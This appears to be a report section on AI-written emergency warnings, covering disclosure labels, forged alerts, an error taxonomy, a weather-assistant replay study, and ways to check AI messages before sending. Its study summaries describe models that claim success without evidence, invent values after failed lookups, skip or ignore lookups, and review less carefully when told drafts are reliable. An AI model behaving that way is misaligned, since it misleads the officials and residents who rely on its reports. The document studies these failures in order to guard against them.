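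The most troubling result for AI labels comes from a study in China, *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which showed 433 people eight GPT-4-written posts on food safety and disease, half of them correct and half false. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red line disclosing that AI had written them. Without the label, readers rated correct posts about 0.84 points more credible than false ones on a 5-point scale. The label lowered the rating of correct posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.71, so readers no longer told them apart. Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made false claims seem objective and correct explanations seem cold.

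This is one study with eight posts and a mostly young, well-educated sample, and the researchers know of no earlier study with the same pattern. But *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, found a smaller effect of the same kind. Some readers took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more because of it. People may wrongly treat a label showing who or what wrote a message as information about whether the message is true.

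A label can also state that an official reviewed the text. Page Center's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports that people in the US and the UK trusted crisis messages more when the sender disclosed its use of AI, particularly when the message stressed human oversight. This fits Altay and Gilardi's finding that the penalty came from readers assuming full automation. However, Long and colleagues found that "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI", but neither label mentioned a person. Readers may care more about whether someone responsible checked the message than about how much AI contributed to it.

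The label "Drafted with AI, checked by officials." takes up 38 characters, which is more than a tenth of a 360-character alert and over two-fifths of a 90-character one. It would also have to be true of every version of the message. It would be false for text that a phone writes for its owner, which no official would have seen, and doubtful if a tired official only skimmed the last of 200 versions.

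Subject to whatever the law requires, an office can avoid much of this conflict by explaining how it uses AI before an emergency. It could publish a page explaining that AI helps with wording and translation, that officials supply the facts, and who approves each message. That would leave space in the alert for the road and the deadline. Nobody has tested whether such a page would satisfy residents who learn about the AI only after a disaster, but the office could at least show that it had not hidden anything. A health department has more room because a letter or web page about vaccination can include the full explanation with the advice.

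### Forged warnings and disaster rumours

People who forge warnings with AI will not label them as AI-written. Wang and colleagues suggest that once genuine senders label AI text, readers may assume that unlabelled text comes from a person and trust it more, even when it is false. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that readers could easily believe a false claim of human authorship. About nine in ten participants who saw the human label believed that a policy expert had written the text, which was written by GPT-4o. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

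*AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) lists fake official warnings among the common fakes, along with footage that exaggerates disaster damage. It recommends "prebunking", or showing people typical fakes before the hurricane, wildfire or flu season so that they recognise them later.

Rumours can do harm without AI. After the 2023 wildfires on Maui, which killed more than 100 people, thousands of social media users claimed that the government had started the fires with an energy weapon. Others claimed that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid, which could frighten survivors away from help they needed. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that rumours now spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up, slowing relief and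 putting lives at risk. AI makes it easier to support such rumours with a convincing video or fake FEMA notice.

Officials can also add to the confusion. The inaccurate hurricane graphic from Alabama came from a real county emergency manager, so a resident who checked only the sender would have accepted it. Anyone who later learned it was wrong would have reason to doubt the next genuine map.

Personalised messages would make forgeries harder to spot. Everyone in a district now receives nearly the same alert, so a text that differs from the neighbours' stands out. If an office sends 200 versions, a difference is no longer a sign of forgery. Suppose Tom, on Oak Lane, receives a text from "Millbrook Emergency Office" with his name and address, telling him alone to leave at once because of a gas leak. It could be a real warning about a pipe under his house, or a burglar could have sent it to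 get him out. The address and the urgency wouldn't help him decide, because a good personalised warning and a scam could both include them.

The channel also affects how easily a warning can be forged. To forge a phone broadcast, someone would have to get past the sender check at FEMA's gateway. Tailored messages would travel by ordinary text, email or app, where a forger can type the name of any office at the top. Technical checks can help, but Tom also needs a way to check a message in a minute.

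Warning offices try to write complete messages so that people spend less time confirming them, but confirming is also how people catch a forgery. Offices should make checking fast instead of discouraging it. If every version of a genuine alert repeats the same public facts, the office can post them on one page that lists the current instruction for each street. Tom's personal text could add advice about his own house, but "Oak Lane: leave by 5 PM" would appear both on his phone and on the page. If the page has no order for Oak Lane, he should call the office on a number he already has, not one in the text.

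## How does an AI error reach the public?

Tom's check against the public page works only if the page is right. If the Millbrook office last updated its list of closed roads an hour ago, the page and his text may both send him down a road that is now under water. An error can enter a warning at any of six points between the river gauge and the reader:

| Point | What goes wrong | Example from the Millbrook flood |
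|---|---|---|
| Data | A fact is missing or out of date | The road list is older than the flooding on Hill Road |
| Reading | The model or an official misunderstands a correct fact | "Bridge Street closed to lorries" becomes "Bridge Street closed" |
| Writing | The model adds a fact that nobody supplied | The text names a shelter that does not exist |
| Matching | A correct text goes to the wrong person | Ana Ortega gets the advice for a house on the hill |
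| Delivery | The text reaches the wrong phones, or arrives late | Eastbank's order to leave sounds across the whole county |
| Repetition | Others pass on a wrong or outdated version | A chatbot repeats the order after the office has cancelled it |

A flawless language model would make no reading or writing errors, but an office using it would still face the other four kinds of error.

### Old news and practice drills

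While Gallup, New Mexico, was responding to monsoon floods in July 2026, an AI news site called Prism McKinley County published a story about a woman drowning in floods. She had died the year before. Lohmann (2026), in *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding*, reports that the new floods had not killed or injured anyone, but that readers blamed them for her death. At a meeting about the floods and a burst water main, city officials also planned a public warning about the site.

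The site had also run a story about a robbery at a Walmart. People shared it about 250 times, although the text dated the robbery to March 2020. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, thinks the site takes its stories largely from Facebook posts because Gallup has so little local reporting left. The daily newspaper in Gallup closed in February. Checking each fact separately would not easily catch such errors, because the woman did drown and the robbery did happen. Facts go out of date much faster in an emergency, and a list of open shelters may be wrong within the hour.

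Software can also misinterpret current information. *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* (Leh, 2026) reports that an AI-generated alert in Waco, Texas, announced an officer shooting that was really a training exercise. Six months earlier, an app had reported a fire drill in Frederick, Colorado, as a real emergency.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness errors, in which a model adds facts that its input does not support, from inferential errors, in which it draws an invalid conclusion from valid premises. The drill alerts look like inferential errors. Somebody in Waco may have said during the exercise that an officer was down, and the software may have concluded that one really was.

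### Replaying real weather alerts

The best evidence on missing data comes from Fadurudeen's replay of real alerts, which began with a wrong answer in Tucson, Arizona. During a flash flood warning there, he tested Stormwise, the weather assistant he had built, alongside a stripped-down version without access to official alerts. The stripped-down version answered that no alerts were active, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

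To find out how common such answers were, he set a computer to record alerts and weather conditions for 67 cities between 19 and 23 October 2026. He needed his own record because the weather service's feed shows only the alerts active at the time. From the records he built 117 cases: 69 with an alert in force, 32 in US cities with no alert, and 16 outside the US, which the weather service does not cover.

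He then gave every case to Claude Sonnet 4.6 under five conditions, which varied the model's instructions and whether it received the alerts. An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied the alert or implied that conditions were calm, and as a false alarm if it rated the danger above "none" in a city with no alert.

| Condition | Alerts supplied | Instructions | False reassurance | False alarm |
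|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full assistant | Yes | Detailed | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts only | Yes | Neutral | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| No alerts | No | Neutral | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 (96.9%) |
| No alerts, with disclosure | No | Neutral, plus an order to admit that it cannot see live alerts | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| Bare question | No | None | 0 of 69 | Not measured |

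The zero for the bare question means little, because the model answered all 69 times by asking what the user was preparing for.

Without alerts, only 17 of the 69 answers responded properly to the actual hazard. Of the rest, 26 implied calm, 19 dealt with a different hazard, and seven played the danger down. Implied calm may be more dangerous than the flat denial in Tucson, since a user can look up whether an alert exists but is less likely to question a remark about a quiet evening.

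Telling the model to say when it lacked information did not help. With that instruction, 12 answers included a disclosure that the model could not see alerts, but 31 still described calm conditions or no immediate threat. The rise from 26 to 31 could easily be chance, and there is no sign that the instruction reduced the number of such answers. Many chatbot operators will be tempted to rely on a disclaimer because it is easy to add.

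### Why the alerts were not enough

Supplying the alerts removed false reassurance, but under neutral instructions the model rated the danger as "minor" in 27 of the 32 cases with nothing to report and "moderate" in one. The answer format probably encouraged this, because the software required a main concern, a severity and a list of steps even when the list of alerts was empty.

The full assistant's instructions included a sentence telling it to say plainly when there were no active alerts and not to invent urgency. When Fadurudeen added this sentence to the neutral instructions, false alarms fell from 28 to 10 out of 32. Removing it from the detailed instructions raised them only from zero to one, so something else in those instructions also prevented false alarms. He could not identify what it was.

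These false alarms were mild, and a designer might accept them for the sake of caution. If only ratings of "moderate" or worse count, the condition with alerts and neutral instructions had one false alarm, while each of the two neutral conditions without alerts had 15. But an assistant that reports some concern on almost every quiet day may cause alert fatigue.

An empty list of alerts can mean that there is no alert, that the connection to the weather service failed, or that the place is outside the service's coverage. A model that receives only the empty list cannot tell which is true. Stormwise handles the last case by marking foreign cities as unsupported, and Fadurudeen recommends that every assistant distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked".

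Even a working feed can carry messages that are not warnings. An early version of the data set contained ten tsunami cases, all of which were tests. The Common Alerting Protocol has a status code that marks tests, but the software ignored it. Fadurudeen noticed only because one of the model's answers identified the message as a test. He removed the test messages from the study, but the assistant's own code still did not check the status when he wrote up the results, so it could present a test to a user as a real tsunami warning. A line of ordinary code that checks the status would prevent this more reliably than a capable model would.

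The assistant also gave the model only the event type, severity, urgency, area and headline of each alert. It left out the weather service's description and instructions, so the model had to supply the advice itself. Nobody scored that advice, so an answer that acknowledged a flood warning and then recommended a flooded road would have counted as a success.

Three requests made while an alert was in force, one in Phoenix and two in Los Angeles, returned nothing. The answers in these cases needed nearly all the length the software allowed, and small variations apparently pushed them over the limit. If so, people in the most complicated weather would be the most likely to get no answer.

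### How far the replay can be trusted

The study covers one assistant, one model and four days in late October. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of that time, so it mostly missed short-lived warnings such as those for flash floods and tornadoes. The largest group of alerts, 21 of the 69, concerned the coast. None of the 69 was rated "extreme", the weather service's highest severity, and almost none concerned hurricanes, heat or fire weather. A model might handle a tornado alert differently.

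The person who labelled the answers had also built the assistant and entered it in a competition with prize money. He first judged that 9.1% of the full assistant's answers were falsely reassuring. On rereading them, he decided that they had named the hazard and either played it down or dealt with it correctly, so he wrote finer categories and relabelled everything, which brought the figure to zero. He discloses this, and the categories are sensible, but a second rater might have labelled some answers differently. Zero in 66 answers is also compatible with a true rate as high as 5.5%.

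The study's early results show how quick tests of a chatbot can mislead. A trial with 16 cases suggested that telling the model to admit its ignorance solved the problem completely. An automatic search for telltale phrases then suggested that the instruction cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%, but that search had found only four of the 57 cases identified by hand labelling.

### Towns that do not exist

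On 3 January 2026 the weather service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie in Idaho. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", further south, escaping the stronger gusts. Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’* reports that neither place exists and that several other names on the map were misspelt or wrong. The post stayed up from Saturday until Monday, when the Washington Post asked the agency about it. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1332*, under false or misleading information.

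The agency explained that the office had used AI to make the base map, the background for the forecast. An image generator draws place names as part of the picture instead of copying them from a list of towns, so it can produce letters that only resemble a name. A forecaster who checks the wind figures may not think to check the background. The previous November, a post from the Rapid City office in South Dakota had contained misspelt place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, though the agency did not confirm that AI had made the post.

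An invented town name on a wind forecast harms almost nobody, but on an evacuation map it could leave readers unable to find their own town or unsure whether they were in the zone. The weather communicator Chris Gloninger told Mellen that invented towns also damage public trust, though he doubted that staff would use generative AI for a high-impact event.

Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast in October 2026 as a Category 3 storm. Bittle describes how a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic, made with a chatbot's help, of where the storm might bring a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind. He wanted local organisations to focus on the risk to the county. A meteorologist saw that the graphic was wrong and phoned Laura Myers, who directs the Center for Advanced Public Safety at the University of Alabama. "It did what he wanted it to do," Myers said, "but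 it was not meteorologically accurate."

A reader who knew the area could spot the nonsense in the Idaho map at once, but the Alabama graphic used a real meteorological term and answered a reasonable request. A chatbot asked to show the danger to one county will usually show some, and most residents could not tell whether a forecast supports it. According to Duggins (2026), in *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates*, the Mobile County emergency office was urging people to get updates from a trusted source like the weather service as the storm approached, but the Alabama graphic was itself official.

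### The right text for the wrong reader

Personalised warnings allow an error that a general alert cannot have, in which a correct message goes to the wrong person. If a town has a Mill Street by the river and a Mill Lane on the hill, software that confuses them could tell a family on Mill Street to stay at home during a flood. Reviewers who read the text would find nothing wrong with it, because the advice is right for people on the hill.

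Matching errors depend more on the quality of the records than on the model. If one address in 50 on a registry is out of date, about 2% of the household texts will give advice for the wrong house even if the model makes no mistakes. Software can also match people to places too coarsely. A warning area can end in the middle of a street, but Fadurudeen's study looked up alerts for the centre of each city, so someone in an outlying district could get the result for the centre.

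The AI Incident Database lists reports from December 2017 that the navigation app Waze, which tailors routes to each driver, directed motorists into wildfires. Software that ranks roads only by traffic would rank a road highly if it were empty because everyone else had fled the fire.

A message matched to the right people can still be delivered to the wrong ones. In January 2025, an evacuation alert meant for one fire zone reached phones across Los Angeles County, though no AI had written it. Broadcasters and phone carriers pass on whatever an authority sends them and have no power to question an alert.

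### When chatbots repeat a warning

After an alert goes out, other people and programs retell it. On 29 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami warnings around the ocean, including one for Hawaii at 2:43 pm. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted on the social network X that the authorities had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 pm and that the islands were safe. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that the warning actually stayed in force until after 10:30 pm and that the waves arrived that evening. The waves did no major damage.

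Four minutes after that post, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Two people who asked the same chatbot minutes apart could therefore have made opposite decisions. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so an official who tested it at the right moment would have found nothing wrong. Users also complained about the AI summaries in Google's search results. Google replied that its search updates quickly and that it had since begun showing a dedicated alert feature to people searching for the tsunami.

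Repetition also makes a wrong warning hard to withdraw. An authority can cancel its own alert, but that doesn't remove copies from a news site, a neighbour's phone or a chatbot's answer. The false story of the drowning in Gallup spread through a site with about 7,400 Facebook followers, and the city could only ask people to look elsewhere.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

The best-documented false alert of recent years was caused by people, without AI. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency ran a missile drill around a change of shift. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told the Senate on behalf of the FCC that the drill recording included both "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" and "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". One employee believed the attack was real and sent the alert alone, which the agency's procedures allowed. The supervisor was out of the room because of a misunderstanding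 about which shift would run the drill.

Phone carriers and most broadcasters relayed the alert within seconds. MPR News (2018) and the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* give the times of what followed:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 am | The alert tells people in Hawaii to seek shelter from an incoming missile |
| 8:09 am | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
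| 8:20 am | The agency posts on Twitter and Facebook that there is no threat |
| 8:24 am | The governor, who did not know his Twitter password, passes the post on |
| 8:45 am | A correction goes out to phones, radio and television |

The agency knew about the mistake within two minutes but took another 36 to correct it on the channels that had carried it. It had a missile alert ready to send but no message for correcting a false one, so staff had to create a new code during the confusion. In *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, Hara (2018) attributes the delay mainly to this lack of preparation. The agency's checklist also did not include telling its press officer. Meanwhile, so many people rang 911 that many calls did not connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, a summary by a council of public safety organisations.

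The error was discovered in two minutes, about as fast as anyone could hope, because the sender's colleagues knew it was a drill and the alert sounded on phones all over the state. If one version out of thousands contained a mistake, no colleague would already know it was wrong, and far fewer people would see it. Everyone who opened the Idaho post could see the wrong names on the map, but the names stayed up for two days.

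McGinnis recommended that authorities send a correction through the same systems as the false alert. For a broadcast, this means one more broadcast to the same area. Personalised messages need a separate correction for each mistake, and the office must know which person received which version. It must record this during the emergency because it cannot reconstruct it afterwards.

### One message or 100,000 versions

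Suppose an authority has to warn one million people, and any text it sends has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious error. If it sends everyone the same text, there is a 0.1% chance that all one million people are misinformed, and otherwise nobody is. On average, 1,000 people are misinformed per emergency (0.001 × 1,000,000).

Suppose that a model writes 100,000 versions of a message, each for ten people, and that each version independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On average, about 100 versions will be wrong and about 1,000 people will receive them. That average is the same as for a single message with the same error rate sent to all one million people. However, the chance that at least one version is wrong rises from 0.1% to almost 100%, because with n versions and an error rate p it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

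| Versions | People per version | Wrong versions, on average | People misinformed, on average | Chance of at least one wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

Over 1,000 emergencies, an office that sends everyone the same text would expect to misinform a million people once, while an office that sends 100,000 versions would misinform roughly 800 to 1,200 people in every emergency.

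A steady trickle of errors across many versions of a warning is safer than one error sent to everyone if harm grows faster than the number of people misled. The police might manage a thousand drivers on the wrong road, but a million would block every route out. People with a wrong text would also have neighbours with correct ones, and some would discover the mistake by comparing.

Errors are much harder to notice when a warning goes out in many versions. Suppose that one misinformed reader in 1,000 recognises the mistake and reports it. If a million people receive the same wrong text, about 1,000 of them report it, and the office knows within minutes. If they instead receive 100,000 versions, with 10 people reading each, and 100 versions are wrong, then 1,000 people are misinformed. They send one report on average, and there is a 37% chance that they send none. An official who receives a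 single complaint could reasonably treat it as a one-off, when 99 other versions are also wrong.

They are also harder to correct. If she cannot find the other 99, she must either leave their readers misinformed or tell a million people that some of their instructions may be false. The notice would reach the 1,000 people who need it, but it would also unsettle 999,000 whose instructions were right, and some of them would stop to check when they should be driving.

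The equal averages also make the office with many versions look safer than it is, because they assume the same error rate for every text. Officials can read one text several times before sending it, which they cannot do with 100,000. Tailored texts also contain more facts. If each household's text contains five facts, each wrong 0.1% of the time, the average number of people misinformed rises from 1,000 to about 5,000.

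### One wrong fact in every version

The calculation with 100,000 versions assumes that errors occur independently in each one. That is roughly true of wording slips and mistyped addresses, but not of errors in information the versions share. If Hill Road is flooded but listed as open, every version that sends people down it is wrong, however well the model writes.

If the shared list also has a 0.1% chance of containing such an error, and all the versions rely on it, the average number of people misinformed roughly doubles, to 2,000. Half of that average now comes from rare occasions when all one million people get the wrong road, as they would from a single text. Splitting the warning into versions spreads the risk of separate errors, but not the risk of an error in the shared list.

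The writing errors are not fully independent either, because one model writes all the texts from one set of instructions. If it rewrites "evacuation warning" as "leave now", it will probably do so in many versions at once. If the warning covers one district, most of the people misinformed will be neighbours, who will see the same wrong instruction when they compare phones.

Varied wording can make this worse. Two neighbours who receive identical texts can tell that the texts have one source. If Priya's text says "take Hill Road" and Tom's says "Hill Road is your quickest way out", the two may look like separate confirmations, although both came from the same list. The office's public page, and any chatbot that draws on it, would also recommend Hill Road. The mistake would be found only if someone looked at the road or the office compared its list with an independent source, such as a traffic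 camera.

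## How can AI messages be checked before they are sent?

A traffic camera can show that Hill Road is under water, but the Millbrook office still has to make sure that none of its messages sends people there. Staff cannot read 100,000 versions in time, so the office has to decide what they will check, what software will check and how much risk to accept in the rest.

### Four ways to produce a message

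With fixed templates, people write the sentences in advance, and an official fills in details such as the place and the deadline. The FCC's multilingual phone alerts will work this way.

A pre-approved library holds complete texts for each district, group and language. A model may have drafted them, but people read and correct every one before any emergency. During the emergency, software only selects which text to send.

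A model can also write drafts during the emergency for an official to approve one by one. In live generation, software checks each new text against the official facts and, if it passes, sends it without anyone reading it. Climate RADAR, the South Korean prototype, comes close to this for its low-risk notifications.

| Design | What the office can guarantee | What can still go wrong | Checking during the emergency |
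|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | The fixed sentences are sound | An official fills a slot wrongly or picks the wrong template | Seconds per slot |
| Pre-approved library | Somebody has read every complete text | Software picks the wrong text, or the advice does not suit tonight's flood | Very little |
| Drafts approved one by one | Somebody has opened every text | The official overlooks an error | About 30 seconds per version |
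| Live generation with automatic checks | The checked fields match the official record | Anything that the software does not check | None, unless a text fails |

None of these designs catches an error in the office's own records, such as a flooded road listed as open.

The library's main weakness is that its writers have to foresee the situation. A text telling wheelchair users to leave before the lifts lose power is useless if the power has already failed. Adding slots helps, because an official can then insert the current step-free route into a text that people have already approved. The Warning Lexicon's checked phrases could supply much of the wording. Slots reintroduce the risk of a wrong entry, but checking one road name is much easier than checking a whole message.

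### Reading every version, or only some

Reading 100,000 versions of a message at 30 seconds each would take 833 hours. Twenty reviewers would need almost 42 hours, but the El Paso flood warning was in force for about two. A library of 60 versions would cover five districts, four groups and three languages, and one person could read it in half an hour. Two people could each check the whole library before an emergency and compare their findings.

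An office that wants 100,000 versions can check a random sample instead of reading them all. If a share p of the versions is wrong, the chance of finding no error among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 versions and an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. A reviewer who spends 25 hours reading 3,000 versions and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. To show that it is below 0.01%, she would have to read 30,000 versions, which would take 250 hours.

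An error rate just under 0.1% could still mislead almost 1,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer spots every error she reads. If she spots only half of them, finding none in a sample of 3,000 messages shows only that the rate is below about 0.2%.

A random sample can also miss a small group almost entirely. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 versions are for wheelchair users, and 20 of those recommend a route with steps. The sample will include about six of the 200, and there is a 54% chance that it will include none of the 20 errors. The reviewer would be right that the overall error rate is low, because 20 errors in 100,000 is only 0.02%, but one in ten of the messages for wheelchair users would be wrong.

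The office should therefore sample each group separately. Reading all 200 wheelchair texts takes an hour and 40 minutes. For ten larger groups, reading 300 texts from each takes the same 25 hours as the single sample of 3,000, but finding no errors shows only that each group's error rate is below about 1%. Separate sampling matters most for groups that read a language with little training text, because models are less reliable in those languages. Reviewers for these groups have to know the language.

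A health department with a month to prepare a vaccination campaign has time to spend 25 hours reading sample messages. A flash flood doesn't leave that much time, but an emergency office could check a sample of messages written for practice floods beforehand. The result would apply only to the model and instructions tested, so the office would have to repeat the check if the supplier replaced the model.

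### Checking one message field by field

Software can compare every version with the official alert in far less time than a person needs to read one. Suppose a model drafts this text for the Millbrook flood:

> Millbrook Emergency Office: FLASH FLOOD in Eastbank, from the river to Mill Street, until 8:45 PM. Water will enter homes from about 6:30 PM. Leave now by Bridge Street.

The software finds each fact in the draft and compares it with the official record:

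| Field | Official record | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Flash flood | Flash flood | Match |
| Place | Eastbank, river to Mill Street | Eastbank, river to Mill Street | Match |
| Time | Water in homes from 6:30 PM | From about 6:30 PM | Match |
| Action | Leave now by Hill Road | Leave now by Bridge Street | **Wrong road** |
| Expiry | 7:45 PM | 8:45 PM | **Wrong time** |

The software blocks the draft and returns it with the two wrong fields marked. The hazard, area and expiry are easy to compare because official alerts already include them in machine-readable form. The route is harder because it usually appears only in the free text of the instruction. The office would have to enter it separately, along with a list of local street names for the software to look for.

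The next draft passes on all five fields:

> Millbrook Emergency Office: FLASH FLOOD in Eastbank, from the river to Mill Street, until 7:45 PM. Water may enter some homes from about 6:30 PM, but most floods here are minor. If you want to leave now, use Hill Road.

The draft gives the correct place, times and road, but it turns the order to leave into a suggestion, and its remark about minor floods encourages people to stay. It also omits that Bridge Street is under water. Software can catch some omissions by checking whether items in the record appear in the draft, but only if somebody has marked them as required. It can also require the exact words "Leave now by Hill Road", which this draft lacks. It cannot easily detect a falsely reassuring sentence that contains no checkable fact.

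Strict rules also reject good messages. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) compared a rule-based checker with two AI judges on 19 models' answers to questions that required looking something up. The rules passed 71% of the answers on average, while a majority vote of the rules and the two judges passed 75%, because the rules sometimes failed correct answers that used different words. For example, a rule that looks for "7:45 PM" would reject "a quarter to eight". For warnings, the easy solution is to make the model copy the time, place and action exactly and vary only the rest.

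### Using a second model as the checker

A second language model could judge tone, which fixed rules handle badly, but it can be bad at checking facts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four AI systems 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and deliberately made some of the requests fail. In an early version of their checker, a stronger model decided whether each final answer was invented. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

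Their later version first used ordinary code to check whether the values in an answer appeared in the data and to recalculate totals. The only check left to a model was whether the answer addressed the right question. The model also supervised the work after errors and could send back corrections. Invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

The checks helped least when a request returned only part of the data without reporting an error. Without the checker, 38.3% of those runs ended in an invented answer, and with it 32.1% still did. An answer calculated from half the rows matches those rows, so comparing the two reveals no error. In Millbrook, an alphabetical list of closed roads might break off after Grove Lane. The model could then wrongly report Hill Road as open, and a checker using the same list would miss the mistake. The sender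 of the list could guard against this by stating how many roads it contains, so that the office's software can check that number against the roads received.

An AI reviewer also has to look facts up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, tested a Claude model that reviewed another model's drafts of figures from company accounts. The reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts when it could make no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, although 30% did, it made about seven fewer lookups. An office that tells its AI reviewer that the drafting tool is reliable may therefore get a less careful review.

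Using several AI judges doesn't remove the problem, because they may share blind spots, as Soni acknowledges. Narrow questions make their verdicts more consistent. When Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort failed runs into detailed types of behaviour, the models agreed on only 67%. They agreed on 94% when asked whether each answer was correct, invented or an honest report of failure. A judge asked "Does this text tell people to leave now?" will probably be more consistent than one asked whether the warning is good. Consistent judges can still make the same mistakes, so an office should compare their verdicts with people's before relying on them.

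### Making the model report missing facts

The Claude weather assistant still described calm conditions when it could not see the alerts, even if told to admit that it could not see them. Two other experiments suggest that a stricter format works better than a general instruction to be honest.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a necessary step had already failed, such as a web page not loading, an attachment being missing or the available data being out of date. Each model answered under three sets of instructions. The baseline asked only for an accurate and helpful reply. A transparency instruction added that the model must not claim anything it had not observed and should explain the limitation. The "evidence contract" required four separate fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People scored all 3,600 answers.

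| Outcome | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success without evidence | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented a detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful answer | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The plain instruction worked well for some models and poorly for others. It cut unsupported claims of success from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. Under the evidence contract, the rate was 2% or lower for every model. The contract changed both the wording and the layout, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

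False claims were most common when the user demanded a definite choice. In those tasks, the first three models tested claimed success without evidence 85% of the time under the baseline instructions. Emergency staff often ask such questions, for example "Is Northside School open, yes or no?" A form that offers only "yes" and "no" encourages the model to guess, so it should also include "not confirmed".

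Every task Zhu and colleagues tested involved a failure, so they could not measure whether the contract makes models report problems when the data are fine. An office that got "not confirmed" for every open shelter would soon ignore the label. The tasks were artificial and in English, and they do not report whether a second person would have scored the answers the same way.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that models answer much more honestly when a failed lookup is labelled as a failure. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, for exact values from fictional systems, including weather systems, and made every lookup return an unusable reply. Under a typical business prompt, the model never gave a false value or blamed an invented restriction when the reply carried an error status. When the reply carried the status "ok", the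 model did one or the other in 45.3% of answers for blanked-out values and 18.6% for data that were out of date or unavailable. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%.

An emergency office can have software stop any message the model marks "FAILED", and an official can then send a template that doesn't need the missing facts. The office should also attach the time of the last update to every road and shelter entry, and have ordinary code reject any that are too old, so that outdated entries aren't mistaken for current ones.

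The model should not fetch the official alert itself either. Soni gave 19 models 750 questions that required a lookup and planted answers that differed from what a model might remember. The best model, Grok 4.3, handled 86.3% correctly. It never made the lookup on 11.8% of the questions and ignored the result on 1.7%. Newer models probably do better, but an office can remove the risk of a skipped lookup by having its software put the alert into every request. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the CrisiText experiments, ignored the result in 30% of cases, so a county that runs it on its own computers would still need to check whether each draft uses the alert.

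### The official who has to approve

Having a person read a draft is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people tend to accept what a machine proposes even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

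The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of time pressure. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their performance overall, but at a rate of about 7%, experts who had been right on their own gave a worse answer after seeing a wrong estimate. Under a time limit, these errors were no more frequent but were larger, and the experts relied on the AI more. Earlier findings on time pressure are mixed, and some studies found that people relied less on automation when time was critical.

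Experts doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias than these studies imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing strong automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did realistic work. An emergency manager knows her county and cares whether the warning is right, which should help. But she may also be alone at 3 am, checking the 150th nearly identical text.

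Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those with access to ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with access to advice without those errors.

The layout of the approval screen may matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If approving a draft takes one click and changing it takes six, tired officials will approve more bad drafts. The screen could instead show the five fields beside the official record and make rejecting as easy as approving. The official could also enter the road and the deadline before seeing the draft, so that she checks it against her own decision.

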